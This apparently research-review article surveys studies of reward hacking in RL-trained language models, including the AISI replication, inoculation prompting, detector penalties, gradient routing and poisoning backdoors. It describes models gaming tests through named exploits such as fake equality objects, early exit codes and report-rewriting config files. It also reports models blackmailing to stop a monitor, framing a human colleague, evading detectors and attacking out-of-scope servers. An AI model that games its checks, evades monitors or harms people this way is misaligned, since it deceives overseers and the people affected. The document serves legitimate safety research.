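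Yudelson and Ivanov found a more limited effect. They trained the open models GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of hackable coding environments without telling them about the exploits. In new environments, including a chess game against a strong program, the trained models attempted hacks much more often than the untrained ones, and succeeded more often. One new environment tested whether a model would use more processors than it was allowed. A trained model instead did its long calculations before the timer started and reused the results.

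The models usually tried the first exploit they thought of and stopped, even if it failed. In a maze environment, they could have found the file that computed the reward and seen how to game it. The few times a model did look, it gamed the reward successfully. Yudelson and Ivanov had expected this kind of searching to carry over more widely, since it would have earned a lot of reward in training.

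Some of the evidence comes from supervised training, in which a model imitates examples instead of learning from rewards. Taylor, Chua and colleagues used this design in *School of Reward Hacks* (2025). In each example, the prompt reveals a poor grading method, such as scoring a thank-you note by counting phrases like "grateful", and the assistant exploits it. Many of the tasks don't involve computers. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary, models trained on these examples also cheated on new tasks, some more realistic and some with more blatant exploits. Some models, but not all, also became misaligned in other ways.

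This research dates back at least to Denison and colleagues (2024). According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), they showed that models trained on low-stakes examples of reward hacking found new hacks in new environments and, in some cases, misbehaved more broadly.

### The UK AI Security Institute's replication

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to hack its production coding environments became misaligned in unrelated tests. Outsiders could not tell whether this would happen with other models, because they did not have Anthropic's environments or its models' weights. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a replication with open models and tools, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

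They trained two Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and two GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion. The tasks were competition programming problems, which they filtered until Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. Three exploits worked on these problems:

- returning an object that counts as equal to any expected answer
- ending the program with a success code before the tests run
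- adding a configuration file that changes the test report to "passed"

In the prompted runs, the system prompt used during training described these exploits and told the model not to use them. In the document runs, Golechha and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on about 70,000 synthetic articles, papers and blog posts about the exploits, then gave no hints in the training prompts. They also did comparison runs with the same reinforcement learning but with the exploits disabled. These runs help separate the effects of cheating from those of further training, which can change a model's behaviour even if it doesn't cheat.

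Four tests measured misalignment. Two are sets of questions, one from the study that discovered emergent misalignment and one about the model's own alignment. The other two place the model in a scenario where it can act. In the monitor test, a company is about to commission a system that can detect misaligned models, and the model has information it could use as blackmail to stop it. In the colleague test, the model is a trading assistant. Its firm will expand the AI trading programme if one more human portfolio manager turns out to have broken the rules, so the model could gain by inventing a violation.

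A judge model counted a response as misaligned only if it showed clear ill intent, such as deliberate harm or power-seeking. The table shows the percentage of misaligned responses in selected runs that learned to hack. The prompted runs shown are among the most misaligned of their kind. Runs marked 1 and 2 differ only in random seed.

| Run | Questions from the original study | Questions about alignment | Monitor test | Colleague test |
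|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompted | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 18.0 |
| Olmo 32B, prompted | 1.2 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompted | 1.3 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| Olmo 7B, documents, 1 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 65.0 |
| Olmo 7B, documents, 2 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 39.0 |
| Olmo 32B, documents, 1 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 25.0 |
| Olmo 32B, documents, 2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

The models showed most of their misalignment in the colleague and monitor tests, and hardly any in their answers to questions. They differed in which of the two tests they failed more often. GPT-OSS 20B resorted to blackmail or similar measures far more often than it framed a colleague, while Olmo 7B did the opposite. Changing only the random seed moved Olmo 7B's rate in the colleague test from 65% to 39%.

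Some of these figures are less alarming when compared with runs in which the exploits were disabled. Olmo 32B's average misalignment after the document runs was significantly higher than in its comparison run. The evidence for Olmo 7B is weaker, despite its 65%, because its comparison run also became more misaligned. Most of the prompted models did worse than their comparison runs on the monitor and colleague tests, but GPT-OSS 120B barely changed. The prompted comparison runs all used a drift penalty of 0.02, so the hacking runs without a penalty differed from them in the penalty as well as the hacking.

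In the document runs, neither GPT-OSS model learned to hack, so those runs cannot show whether hacking would have changed the models' behaviour elsewhere. The documents also made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B significantly more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, an effect Anthropic had not found with its model.

A third set of runs, which combined the documents with the prompts because of a configuration mistake, produced the most extreme examples of misalignment. One Olmo 7B run framed its colleague 71% of the time. Average misalignment rose significantly in three of the four models but fell significantly in GPT-OSS 120B.

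Golechha and colleagues also give an overall misalignment score for each run. The score for the first Olmo 7B document run is 12.8%, but the four rates in the table average about 19%. The published score matches the sum of those rates divided by six, the number of tests in Anthropic's original set, although the replication had dropped two of them. The other runs in the table fit the same pattern, so a plain average of the four tests would be 50% higher than the published score for each run.

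### Why the replication's results were so uneven

Golechha and colleagues offer several possible explanations. They tested no models above 120 billion parameters, and larger ones might show the effect more consistently. They also used only three exploits, which a model can memorise, whereas a large variety might force it to learn a more general way of seeking reward. Open models may also associate reward hacking with immorality less strongly than Claude does. Or they may have a weaker sense of who they are, as many cannot reliably give their own name, and so may not conclude much about themselves from having cheated.

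The tests may also have missed some misalignment. Models that had learned to hide or omit the exploit in their written reasoning might do the same with bad intentions. To check the tests, Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 32B on insecure code, the method that first revealed emergent misalignment. Its overall score rose by only about four percentage points, and its answers to the two sets of questions hardly changed. Low rates on those questions are therefore weak evidence that a small open model has not changed.

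Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a more consistent result with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that only a hack could earn the reward, and described the exploits in the prompt. They did five runs per condition and used a version of the environment without exploits for comparison. Misalignment rose as the model learned to hack, but not in runs where it never learned to.

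So a 70-billion-parameter model can show the effect clearly, which is evidence against size as the main explanation for AISI's uneven results. But the two studies' scores are not comparable. Eight of the ten components in Jose and Stastny's score come from an automated auditor that holds conversations with the model and a judge that rates them. Some components cover relatively mild faults, such as disappointing behaviour. Jose and Stastny's training environment was also extreme, because it never rewarded an honest solution.

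Yudelson and Ivanov's models learned to hack frequently without becoming more misaligned. Scores on Anthropic's six tests stayed near zero, except that Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed the monitor test both before and after training. An automated audit found no significant differences between the trained and untrained GPT-OSS-120B. The models' exploits were more varied than those in AISI's work, so the result does not support the idea that variety leads to more misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that variety instead reduces misalignment, because a model with many different exploits learns separate strategies and never comes to see itself as a cheat.

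Khursheed and colleagues, who used some of the same environments, also found almost no extreme misalignment in GPT-OSS-20B, but they did find slightly more harmful actions in simulated workplace situations. One version of the model, first trained to follow a written set of principles, lied more after learning to hack. However, training on ordinary bug-fixing tasks also increased lying, so the exploits may not have been the cause.

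A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post adds that several earlier attempts to produce broad misalignment by teaching models to hack had failed and remained unpublished. If so, broad misalignment is harder to produce than the published experiments suggest. On balance, the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning on exploitable tasks can cause unrelated misbehaviour but often does not. Nobody can yet predict which models will be affected.

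### What supervised training can show about reinforcement learning

Supervised experiments such as *School of Reward Hacks* are cheap and easy to control. The researcher decides which exploits the model sees and how often, and does not have to wait for the model to discover them. If imitating harmless cheating makes a model misbehave in other ways, the model must already connect cheating with that misbehaviour in some way, because the examples contain none of it.

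But this design cannot show whether a model would have found the exploits through its own attempts, or how quickly they would have spread. It may also exaggerate their effect on the rest of the model's behaviour, because someone else wrote the examples and they show obvious cheating from the start. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own rollouts, and its earliest exploits may be honest mistakes that happen to pass, as EleutherAI observed. Rewarding these mistakes is less likely to teach the model that it is a cheat.

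There is some direct evidence that the training method matters. Both of Yudelson and Ivanov's models became broadly misaligned after supervised training on insecure code, but not after learning to hack through reinforcement learning. The comparison is imperfect because the trained behaviour also differed. Insecure code can harm the person who asked for it, while hacking a test mainly deceives a grader.

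Results from supervised training apply directly to distillation, and Khalifa and colleagues found that later reinforcement learning can amplify what a model learns from it.

### A trick, a habit or a changed self-image

A model that cheats after training may have learned one of three things. It may have memorised a trick that it applies wherever the task looks familiar. It may have acquired a general habit of looking for exploits. Or its self-image may have changed, so that it now acts like the kind of AI that cheats, with whatever other behaviour it associates with such an AI. These possibilities predict different behaviour:

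| What the model learned | Same exploit on new tasks | New exploits | Misbehaviour with no score to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A memorised trick | Yes | No | No |
| A habit of seeking exploits | Yes | Yes | No |
| A changed self-image | Yes | Probably | Yes |

There is evidence that AISI's models memorised tricks. A reader downloaded one of the replication's checkpoints and deleted the model's reasoning before it wrote its answer. The model still hacked in all 20 samples, so it didn't need to work out the exploit each time.

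In Yudelson and Ivanov's experiment, GPT-OSS-120B behaved more as if it had a habit of cheating. It often wrote "let's cheat" and then considered several ways of doing so. But hacking increased a lot in coding environments and little or not at all in many others, whereas a strong general habit should have raised it about equally wherever there was a score to game. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that their models had learned a collection of reusable tricks and a slight preference for using them.

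Jose and Stastny provide the best evidence that what a model associates with cheating can affect how learning to cheat changes its other behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama on about 19,000 synthetic documents that described reward hackers as consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and then taught it to cheat on programming tests. The model gave consequentialist answers to moral questions much more often. Neither the documents alone nor the cheating alone had a comparable effect. If the model had only memorised a trick for passing the tests, its answers about ethics would not have changed. But the researchers created this association on purpose, so the experiment does not show how strong such associations are in an ordinary model.

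The AISI results are harder to interpret. The models misbehaved most often in tests where wrongdoing achieves something, such as expanding a trading programme. A model that had only learned to pursue success by any available means might frame a colleague without having a generally bad character. It would have little reason to give malicious answers to ordinary questions, and AISI's models rarely did. But even training on insecure code hardly changed Olmo 32B's answers to such questions, so the rarity of malicious answers can't rule out a changed self-image.

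A better test would compare pairs of situations that differ only in whether misbehaviour improves a score or helps complete a task. A model with a habit of seeking exploits should misbehave much more when misbehaviour helps, while a model with a changed self-image should also misbehave when there is nothing to gain. Researchers could also suppress patterns of internal activity like those that *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) linked to a misaligned persona. If this stopped the blackmail but not the hacking, the two would have different causes, and a changed self-image would be a likely explanation for the blackmail.

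### Why skills can improve while dispositions worsen

Training can make a model better at a task and also more likely to cheat, because it reinforces every rewarded rollout, whether honest or not. If seven honest solutions and one exploit in a group earn the same reward, seven-eighths of the reinforcement goes to honest work and one-eighth to cheating.

In Khursheed and colleagues' experiment, learning to hack only slightly lowered scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen little sign of the hacking.

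Exploits can also exercise skills that help with honest work. To replace a command shell or find out which test is running, a model has to read files, use tools and understand how software fits together. But if exploits replace most honest attempts, the model gets little practice at the task itself, which is why accuracy fell so sharply in some runs by Wu and Tang and by Khalifa and colleagues.

Leaky unit tests did little harm to accuracy because the wrong programs were varied, but that variety may not protect the model's dispositions. Exploits can be just as varied in their details, but if the model represents them all as cheating, every reward for an exploit strengthens a general tendency to cheat, even when no exploit appears twice. Yudelson and Ivanov's results suggest that the model may instead learn exploits as largely separate techniques.

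*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* compares two versions of OpenAI's o3-mini trained with reinforcement learning. The rate of deception about tool use rose during training in the model that learned to hack unit tests and fell in the one that did not. Reinforcement learning therefore does not inherently make models less honest, and a test of programming ability would not show the difference between these two.

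### Reports on frontier models in 2026

Khursheed and colleagues cite reports of two serious incidents in 2026 in which leading models recognised a limit and crossed it anyway. METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and found that the agents had noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. Anthropic described a Claude model that kept attacking real targets after arguing that they were simulated.

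These incidents resemble the behaviour that exploitable environments can teach. METR's August 2026 report concluded that the attack on Hugging Face seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how an evaluation's scorer worked. That fits a habit of seeking exploits better than a general wish to do harm, although a single incident can't show what a model has learned.

Khursheed and colleagues suggest that training that rewards breaking rules could be one factor in such incidents, but they do not trace either incident to particular training environments. To do that, a developer would have to train a second model without the suspected environments, or with their exploits removed, and compare how the two models behave in the same situation. The reasoning a model writes during an incident can show what it was trying to do, but not which training tasks made it behave that way.

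## What limits or widens the spread of learned cheating

A training run could tolerate more exploitable environments if the cheating a model learned there did no harm elsewhere. Developers can try to stop a model from learning exploits, or they can let it cheat during training and try to limit what it learns from doing so. Penalizing detected hacks has worked well when the detector caught every hack, but when it missed some, models often switched to those. Telling the model that cheating is allowed has prevented broader misalignment in some experiments, although the models still cheated.

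### Telling the model that the exploit is allowed

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that permits or even requests the exploit. The developer removes the instruction before the model is deployed. Without the instruction, a model that ends a program early to escape the tests is breaking the rules. If the prompt says that this is fine, the same rollout becomes an example of following instructions. Training still reinforces the exploit, but it should do less to strengthen whatever else the model associates with cheating.

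Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models with a prompt that called hacking acceptable. As Jose and Stastny summarise the result, the models learned to hack but did not become broadly misaligned. This was the most reliable of the remedies Anthropic tested. Two research groups had introduced the method for supervised training in 2025.

Jose and Stastny got the same result with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in their environment where the model could earn the reward only by hacking. One of their prompts included the words "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Models that learned to hack under such prompts scored about the same on misalignment as models that never learned to hack.

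AISI's replication did not find this benefit. The researchers trained Olmo 7B six times, each with a different instruction, from a ban on hacking to a request for it. The model learned to hack every time, and soonest when the prompt encouraged it. The highest rates of misbehaviour in the monitor and colleague tests came from runs with inoculation prompts, the opposite of what Anthropic had found. But there was only one run per instruction, most of the misalignment rates were low, and in the researchers' other experiments such rates varied widely between runs that differed only in random seed. The researchers consider the result inconclusive.

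Inoculation prompting might also stop a model from hacking once the instruction is gone, but the evidence is mixed. It nearly eliminated hacking in Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic puzzle, though the model's honest success rate fell early in training and only partly recovered. When Qwen3-4B could overwrite its tests, some runs ended with little hacking and others with almost constant hacking. The prompt that gave the best protection also reduced programming accuracy the most.

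### Documents that call hacking acceptable

An instruction in the training prompt helps only if the developer controls that training. Jose and Stastny therefore tested whether they could inoculate a model in advance. They fine-tuned Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. The synthetic documents described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. They then trained the model in the exploitable environment.

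The documents led the model to speak favourably of hacking, maintain this view in debates and rate its own hacks more positively. But after learning to hack, it was more misaligned than models that had never read the documents. Its overall misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. It also learned to hack faster, and nearly every run was hacking after 10 to 15 steps.

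Some of the difference existed before reinforcement learning, because the documents alone made the model more likely to misbehave in the monitor test. Leaving out that test did not change the main result. Prompts that permitted hacking still reduced misalignment in these models, though one worked unreliably.

Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened an existing association between hacking and misalignment instead of replacing it. Their earlier documents about consequentialism succeeded, but those only had to create a new association. The documents in this study contained about 200 million tokens, far fewer than a model reads in pretraining, so a larger collection might work better. The study used one model and one environment, but it gives developers a reason not to rely on what a model says about cheating to predict how further training will affect the model.

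### Training a character that does not cheat

Before training GPT-OSS-20B on the exploitable coding environments, Khursheed and colleagues tried to make it more resistant by teaching it a written constitution, whose rules included being honest and never gaming an evaluation. They trained it on documents about the constitution, then on example answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, using a judge that graded how well it followed the rules.

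The character-trained models learned to hack, as did the ordinary model, whose hack rate on the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks rose from 3% to 38%. But on the text tasks from *School of Reward Hacks*, the character-trained models hacked only about half as often as the ordinary model after the same training. They had also hacked less on these tasks before the training, so part of what they had learned from character training evidently survived in situations unlike the coding environments.

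Continuing to reward the model for following the constitution did not reduce hacking on the coding tasks. Khursheed and colleagues devoted about a quarter of each training step to questions about the constitution's rules, including questions about gaming a metric, but good answers in conversation did not carry over to programming with tools. Including reasons for the rules in the constitution also made little difference.

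Character training may make some cheating harder to catch. On the impossible SWE-bench tasks, three detectors flagged a smaller share of the character-trained models' hacks than of the ordinary model's. The character-trained models seemed to hack on tasks where the hacks were harder to recognise.

A separate experiment suggests how a model can break a rule it still remembers. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests written as mathematics problems. The character-trained models often reasoned that their rules did not apply. One, for example, argued that a shiv was "just a small weapon". Such reasoning preceded 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% of the ordinary model's.

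These experiments cannot show whether character training stops cheating from causing extreme misalignment, because even the ordinary model showed almost none. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one model per constitution, and every coding environment was exploitable. If most of the environments had not been exploitable, training might have weakened the character less.

### Penalising detected hacks

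If a detector can recognise a hack, the training software can lower the reward for it. Detection was easy in Khalifa and colleagues' puzzle because every hack changed a file, so comparing the files exposed it. An honest solution earned a reward of 1, and a successful hack earned 1 minus a penalty of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. All three penalties brought hacking below 20% in Qwen2.5-7B, which had earlier been trained to imitate a collection of examples that included hacks. Larger penalties worked better, and the model's honest success rate kept improving.

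Higher penalties also reduced the model's hack rate on other tasks, from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on a LeetCode collection, where the hacks took a different form. Prompts that prohibited changes to the tests reduced hacking in the puzzle too, but they lowered the honest success rate much more than the penalties did. The stricter prompt drove it to zero, and the milder one left it near 40%.

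A partial penalty lowers a hack's advantage only if the group also contains an honest solution, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group with one hack and 15 failures, the hack's advantage is 3.9 whether its reward is 1 or a penalty of 0.75 cuts it to 0.25. If one of the failures is replaced by an honest solution, the same penalty lowers the hack's advantage from 2.6 to 0.7 and raises the honest solution's from 2.6 to 3.8. On tasks that the model never solves honestly, GRPO keeps reinforcing the hack unless the penalty removes its whole reward.

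### The test-overwriting comparison

The environment in which Qwen3-4B can overwrite its tests allows a direct comparison of several interventions. The model gets 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for acceptable code. Before training, it hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of rollouts. After 200 training steps without any intervention, it hacked about 79% of new problems. In another 14%, it solved the problem but also overwrote the test function.

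In December 2025, the researchers who built the environment published a comparison with three runs per setting. When a detector flagged a rollout, they either subtracted a penalty from its reward or left it out of the update. The detectors included a judge model and a probe, which is a small classifier applied to the model's internal activity.

| Intervention | Hacking after training |
|---|---|
| None | About 79% |
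| Exact detector, penalty | About 0% |
| Exact detector, flagged rollouts left out | 0.9% |
| Detector made wrong at random 10% of the time, penalty | 15% on average, with one run of three hacking |
| Probe, penalty | 0% |
| Probe, flagged rollouts left out | One run of three hacked |
| Judge, flagged rollouts left out | Two runs of three hacked |
| Inoculation prompting | From little to almost constant, depending on the run |

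Leaving out flagged rollouts keeps the hacks in them from being rewarded, but it does not discourage related behaviour. Even with the exact detector, the model overwrote the function while also solving the problem more and more often, and full hacks slowly became more common.

The comparison covered one exploit. A later workshop version, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), added a medical chat environment that partly rewards flattery. The best interventions there matched the performance of models trained without the loophole and did not significantly increase hacking.

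Larger experiments were less encouraging. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* used ten runs per setting, and most runs with penalties from a judge or a probe still ended in hacking. During training, models learned behavior that made these detectors less accurate. Detectors with random errors, at 70% and 90% accuracy, worked as well as the judge and probe or better, even though the judge and probe were at least as accurate before training. As with graders, errors do the most harm when they follow a pattern that the model can learn.

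The earlier probe probably worked because it was trained on examples of hacks in the same environment, while the later probe was trained on other kinds of data. When the researchers trained a new probe on this environment's hacks, it again suppressed hacking. That remedy works only if the developer has already seen the exploit.

Even a detector that makes only random errors can fail to prevent hacking if the model rarely solves problems honestly. If the detector is 90% accurate and the penalty is 3 points, a hack scores 3.5 points when missed and 0.5 when caught, or 0.8 on average. If the model can solve 35% of the problems, an honest attempt averages about 1.25 points after allowing for false alarms. Hacking scores higher on average once the model solves fewer than 20%. Consistent with this, adding easier problems reduced hacking, with or without a detector.

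### When the detector misses an exploit

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on Khalifa and colleagues' puzzle, where the model could cheat by replacing the tests with ones that always pass, removing the rule about using each number once, or substituting an easier problem. They deliberately used a detector that recognised only the replaced tests.

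Before reinforcement learning, the model hacked in 4.7% of rollouts, including 1.6% in which it removed the number rule. When training penalized detected hacks, the model stopped replacing the tests but removed the number rule in about 26% of rollouts. A developer relying on the detector would have concluded that the model no longer cheated. Changing the size of the penalty gave similar results.

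The same thing happened in six much simpler environments with a 135-million-parameter model. In one, the model earned extra reward for adding "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed" to answers about colours, and the detector missed only "indeed". With penalties for detected hacks, the model consistently used "indeed". Leaving out the detected hacks also produced high rates of undetected hacks in these environments. Ward and colleagues chose environments in which penalties fail in this way, so their results do not show how often this failure happens in practice.

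### Confining cheating to removable parameters

Ward and colleagues' remedy, gradient routing, uses the detector to decide which parts of the model may learn from a rollout. They add two sets of neurons to a frozen model, one to keep and one to delete, and train them as follows:

1. The model makes its rollouts with both sets switched on, and hacks keep their full reward.
2. An unflagged rollout updates both sets.
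3. A flagged rollout updates only the set that the developer will delete, with twice the usual strength.
4. Some updates use separate tasks with only the other set switched on, so that it learns to work alone.
5. After training, the developer deletes the set that learned from the flagged rollouts.

Avoiding the detector earns no extra reward, so the model has no incentive to switch to undetected hacks. In the arithmetic puzzle, the model replaced the tests in up to 38% of rollouts before the deletion. Afterwards, its total hack rate was 1.6%, and its success rate on a version without loopholes was 16 to 19 percentage points higher than before training, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. When Ward and colleagues trained both sets on every rollout and then deleted one, the model still hacked about 22% of the time.

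They also tested the models on versions of HumanEval and LeetCode with loopholes. Adding up the kinds of hack they report gives these approximate rates:

| Training on the puzzle | Hacks on HumanEval | Hacks on LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1% | 12% |
| No intervention | 29% | 63% |
| Penalty for detected hacks | 7% | 39% |
| Inoculation prompting | 6% | 25% |
| Gradient routing, before deletion | 9% | 40% |
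| Gradient routing, after deletion | 1% | 10% |

On LeetCode, the model mostly copied expected answers into its code, which had not been possible in the puzzle. Deleting the neurons also removed this new form of cheating. The comparison somewhat favours gradient routing, because its separate training tasks were LeetCode problems without loopholes. The prompts also closely resembled the puzzle's. In four of five versions with less similar prompts, the model hacked at about its original rate even before the deletion, and the deletion reduced its task performance by 3 to 7 points.

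The model was already earning reward in the puzzle by replacing the tests, so finding the undetected hacks probably offered it little advantage. This cannot fully explain the results in the simpler environments, where in some cases the model kept using undetected hacks during training and deleting the removable neurons still eliminated them. Ward and colleagues suggest that these neurons also absorb some of what the model learns from undetected hacks, but they have little direct evidence.

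Gradient routing can fail if the model hacks so often that it never produces an honest solution to learn from. Useful skills can also end up in the neurons that the developer deletes, and undetected hacks can remain if they have too little in common with detected ones. When only half the puzzle prompts allowed hacks, inoculation prompting worked as well as gradient routing and did not use a detector during training.

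Ward and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, by having it imitate example solutions instead of using reinforcement learning. Half of the solutions contained hacks, and they labelled only a fifth of those. When asked to cheat on 99 new tasks, the trained model never did, while the original model hacked about 30% of them. Without that request, most of the methods they compared led to few hacks, so the benefit was unclear. They trained only one model per method.

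*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* proposes penalising changes in how the model predicts the words of the prompt, while leaving its answers free to change. The penalty is meant to preserve how the model represents the task, and it does not need a detector. Hack rates stayed below 3% on three tasks where ordinary training led to rates of up to 100%.

### Preventing cheating or changing its effects

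| Intervention | Cheating | Broader misalignment | Exploits tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty with a complete detector | Largely or entirely prevented | Reduced in Anthropic's experiments | Several |
| Penalty with a blind spot | Often moves to undetected exploits | Not measured | Several |
| Probe trained on the exploit | Suppressed | Not measured | Test overwriting only |
| Inoculation prompting | Continues in training, with mixed results afterwards | Prevented in two studies, but not in AISI's | Several |
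| Documents approving of hacking | Develops faster | Increased | Several in one environment |
| Character training | Continues in coding, less common in text tasks | Too rare to judge | Many |
| Gradient routing | Almost gone after deletion | Not measured | Several, mostly in simple tasks |

Inoculation prompting has the best evidence for preventing cheating from leading to broader misalignment, but it can leave a model that cheats whenever it has the chance. Gradient routing reduced cheating on new coding tasks more than inoculation prompting did, but nobody has tested whether it also prevents blackmail or sabotage in a model that would otherwise become misaligned.

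Exploits that nobody has noticed remain difficult to address. Penalties and gradient routing need a detector that recognises at least some of the cheating. Inoculation prompting needs no detector, but Jose and Stastny cite earlier work in which complex traits required specific instructions, and a developer cannot write specific instructions about an unknown exploit. These methods are therefore most useful for flaws that a developer can recognise in the rollouts but cannot easily fix in the environment.

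## Whether the number or the share of flawed environments matters

A developer who cannot find every flawed environment can still reduce their share by adding clean ones. Ten flawed environments are 1% of a collection of 1,000 but 0.1% of a collection of 10,000. The effect on cheating depends on whether the new environments take rollouts away from the flawed ones and whether they give the model a reason not to cheat. In experiments with deliberately corrupted training data, adding clean data had little effect when it was unrelated to the unwanted behaviour, and seemed to have more effect when it showed the opposite behaviour. Nobody appears to have run the equivalent experiment with exploitable environments.

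### How often an exploit appears

Suppose a training run spreads 10 million rollouts evenly over 1,000 environments, one of which is flawed. Suppose also that the model uses the exploit in 0.09% of its rollouts there, the rate at which Qwen3-4B first tried to overwrite its tests. The flawed environment gets 10,000 rollouts, so the exploit should appear about nine times even if training never makes it more common. If the developer spreads the same rollouts over 10,000 environments, still with one flawed, that environment gets only 1,000 rollouts and the expected number of exploits falls to 0.9. The chance that the exploit never appears rises from about one in 8,000 to 41%.

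But a developer with ten times as many environments may also train on ten times as many rollouts. The flawed environment then gets 10,000 rollouts again, and the exploit should again appear nine times.

| Total rollouts | Environments | Flawed environments | Rollouts per environment | Expected appearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 9 |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.9 |
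| 100 million | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 9 |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 9 (0.9 in each) |

All four rows follow from one formula:

*expected appearances = rollouts per environment × number of flawed environments × exploit rate*

With a fixed budget, each clean environment the developer adds leaves fewer rollouts for the flawed ones, so how often exploits appear depends on the share of flawed environments. If the budget grows with the collection, it depends on the number of flawed environments instead. In the last row, if the ten flawed environments all allow the same exploit, all nine appearances reinforce one behaviour. If each has its own exploit, a typical exploit appears once or not at all.

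A larger budget can still weaken the effect of each appearance of a flawed environment. If the developer uses ten times as many rollouts per training step, each rollout has about a tenth of its previous weight in the update. If the developer takes ten times as many steps, each appearance keeps its weight, but ten times as many updates on other tasks separate one appearance from the next. The effect of those updates depends on what the model learns from the other tasks.

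### When clean environments discourage cheating

A clean environment directly discourages an exploit only if the model tries the exploit there. A mathematics problem has no test file, so no rollout can lose reward by overwriting one. Adding a million such problems would not directly discourage the model from overwriting tests elsewhere.

A coding task with write-protected tests is different. A model that spends its attempt trying to overwrite them fails, while honest solutions in the same group succeed, so training makes the attempt less likely. Suppose the model solves a share *h* of all tasks honestly and tries the exploit equally often in flawed and clean environments. As long as the exploit is rare and the groups are large, the mean reward in a group is about *h*. An exploit scores 1 − *h* above the mean in a flawed environment and *h* below it in a clean one. If a share *s* of the environments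 is flawed, the exploit's average advantage is

*(s × (1 − h) − (1 − s) × h) ÷ √(h × (1 − h)) = (s − h) ÷ √(h × (1 − h))*

With 5% of environments flawed and an honest success rate of 30%, the exploit's average advantage is −0.55, so training suppresses it. The exploit would spread only if more than 30% of the environments were flawed. To a model that cannot tell the environments apart, an exploit that works in half of them is much like one that works half the time. Egashira and colleagues' models did not adopt the "python" loophole when it worked only half the time.

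This protection disappears if the model can recognise the flawed environments. It can then use the exploit only in those environments, where its advantage is +1.53 however many clean environments the developer adds. Clean tasks that the model never solves don't help either, because they produce no update. Clean tasks also don't help if the model can try the exploit and still do the work, because the attempt doesn't reduce its reward.

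*Malice in Agentland* (2025) gives an example of misbehaviour that does not reduce the reward. A model learned a hidden malicious behaviour from fine-tuning data that was 5% poisoned. One further pass of GRPO training on the same benchmark raised its success on ordinary tasks from 35.4% to 44.6%, but the hidden behaviour still appeared in 99.7% of tests. The paper explains that rewarding only the outcome does not discourage misbehaviour that leaves the task complete. A longer run might have weakened the behaviour, but the first pass had no measurable effect on it.

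An experiment by Khursheed and colleagues shows how well a model can learn to tell two situations apart. They rewarded GPT-OSS-20B for answering harmful requests written as mathematics problems and penalised it for answering the same requests in plain form. Each request appeared once in each form, so half the examples opposed the behaviour. After 60 steps, the model gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests written as mathematics, up from 8%, while its rate on plain requests barely rose. The opposing examples kept the behaviour from spreading to plain requests but did not stop the model from learning it where it was rewarded.

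Rewarding good behaviour on other prompts helped only a little. When Khursheed and colleagues rewarded their character-trained models for following the constitution on some of these prompts, the models still gave harmful answers to 65% of the mathematical requests after 120 steps. Without that reward, their rate by then was about the same as the ordinary model's. In the coding environments, a similar addition did not reduce hacking.

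### The 250 poisoned documents

The best-known evidence that the number matters comes from pretraining. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs to slip more poisoned documents into a model's training text when there is more of that text. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, normally on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text and repeated every setting with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

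Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to give the model a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger, so that it would write gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise. To test this, Souly and colleagues had the models continue 300 clean passages with and without the trigger, and measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the output. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

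A hundred documents were not enough for any model, but 250 were enough at every size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The smallest model was the least affected, whereas it should have been the most affected if the share had been decisive. Charts in Anthropic's account of the study show perplexity increasing by about 240 for this model and by roughly 400 to 500 for the larger ones.

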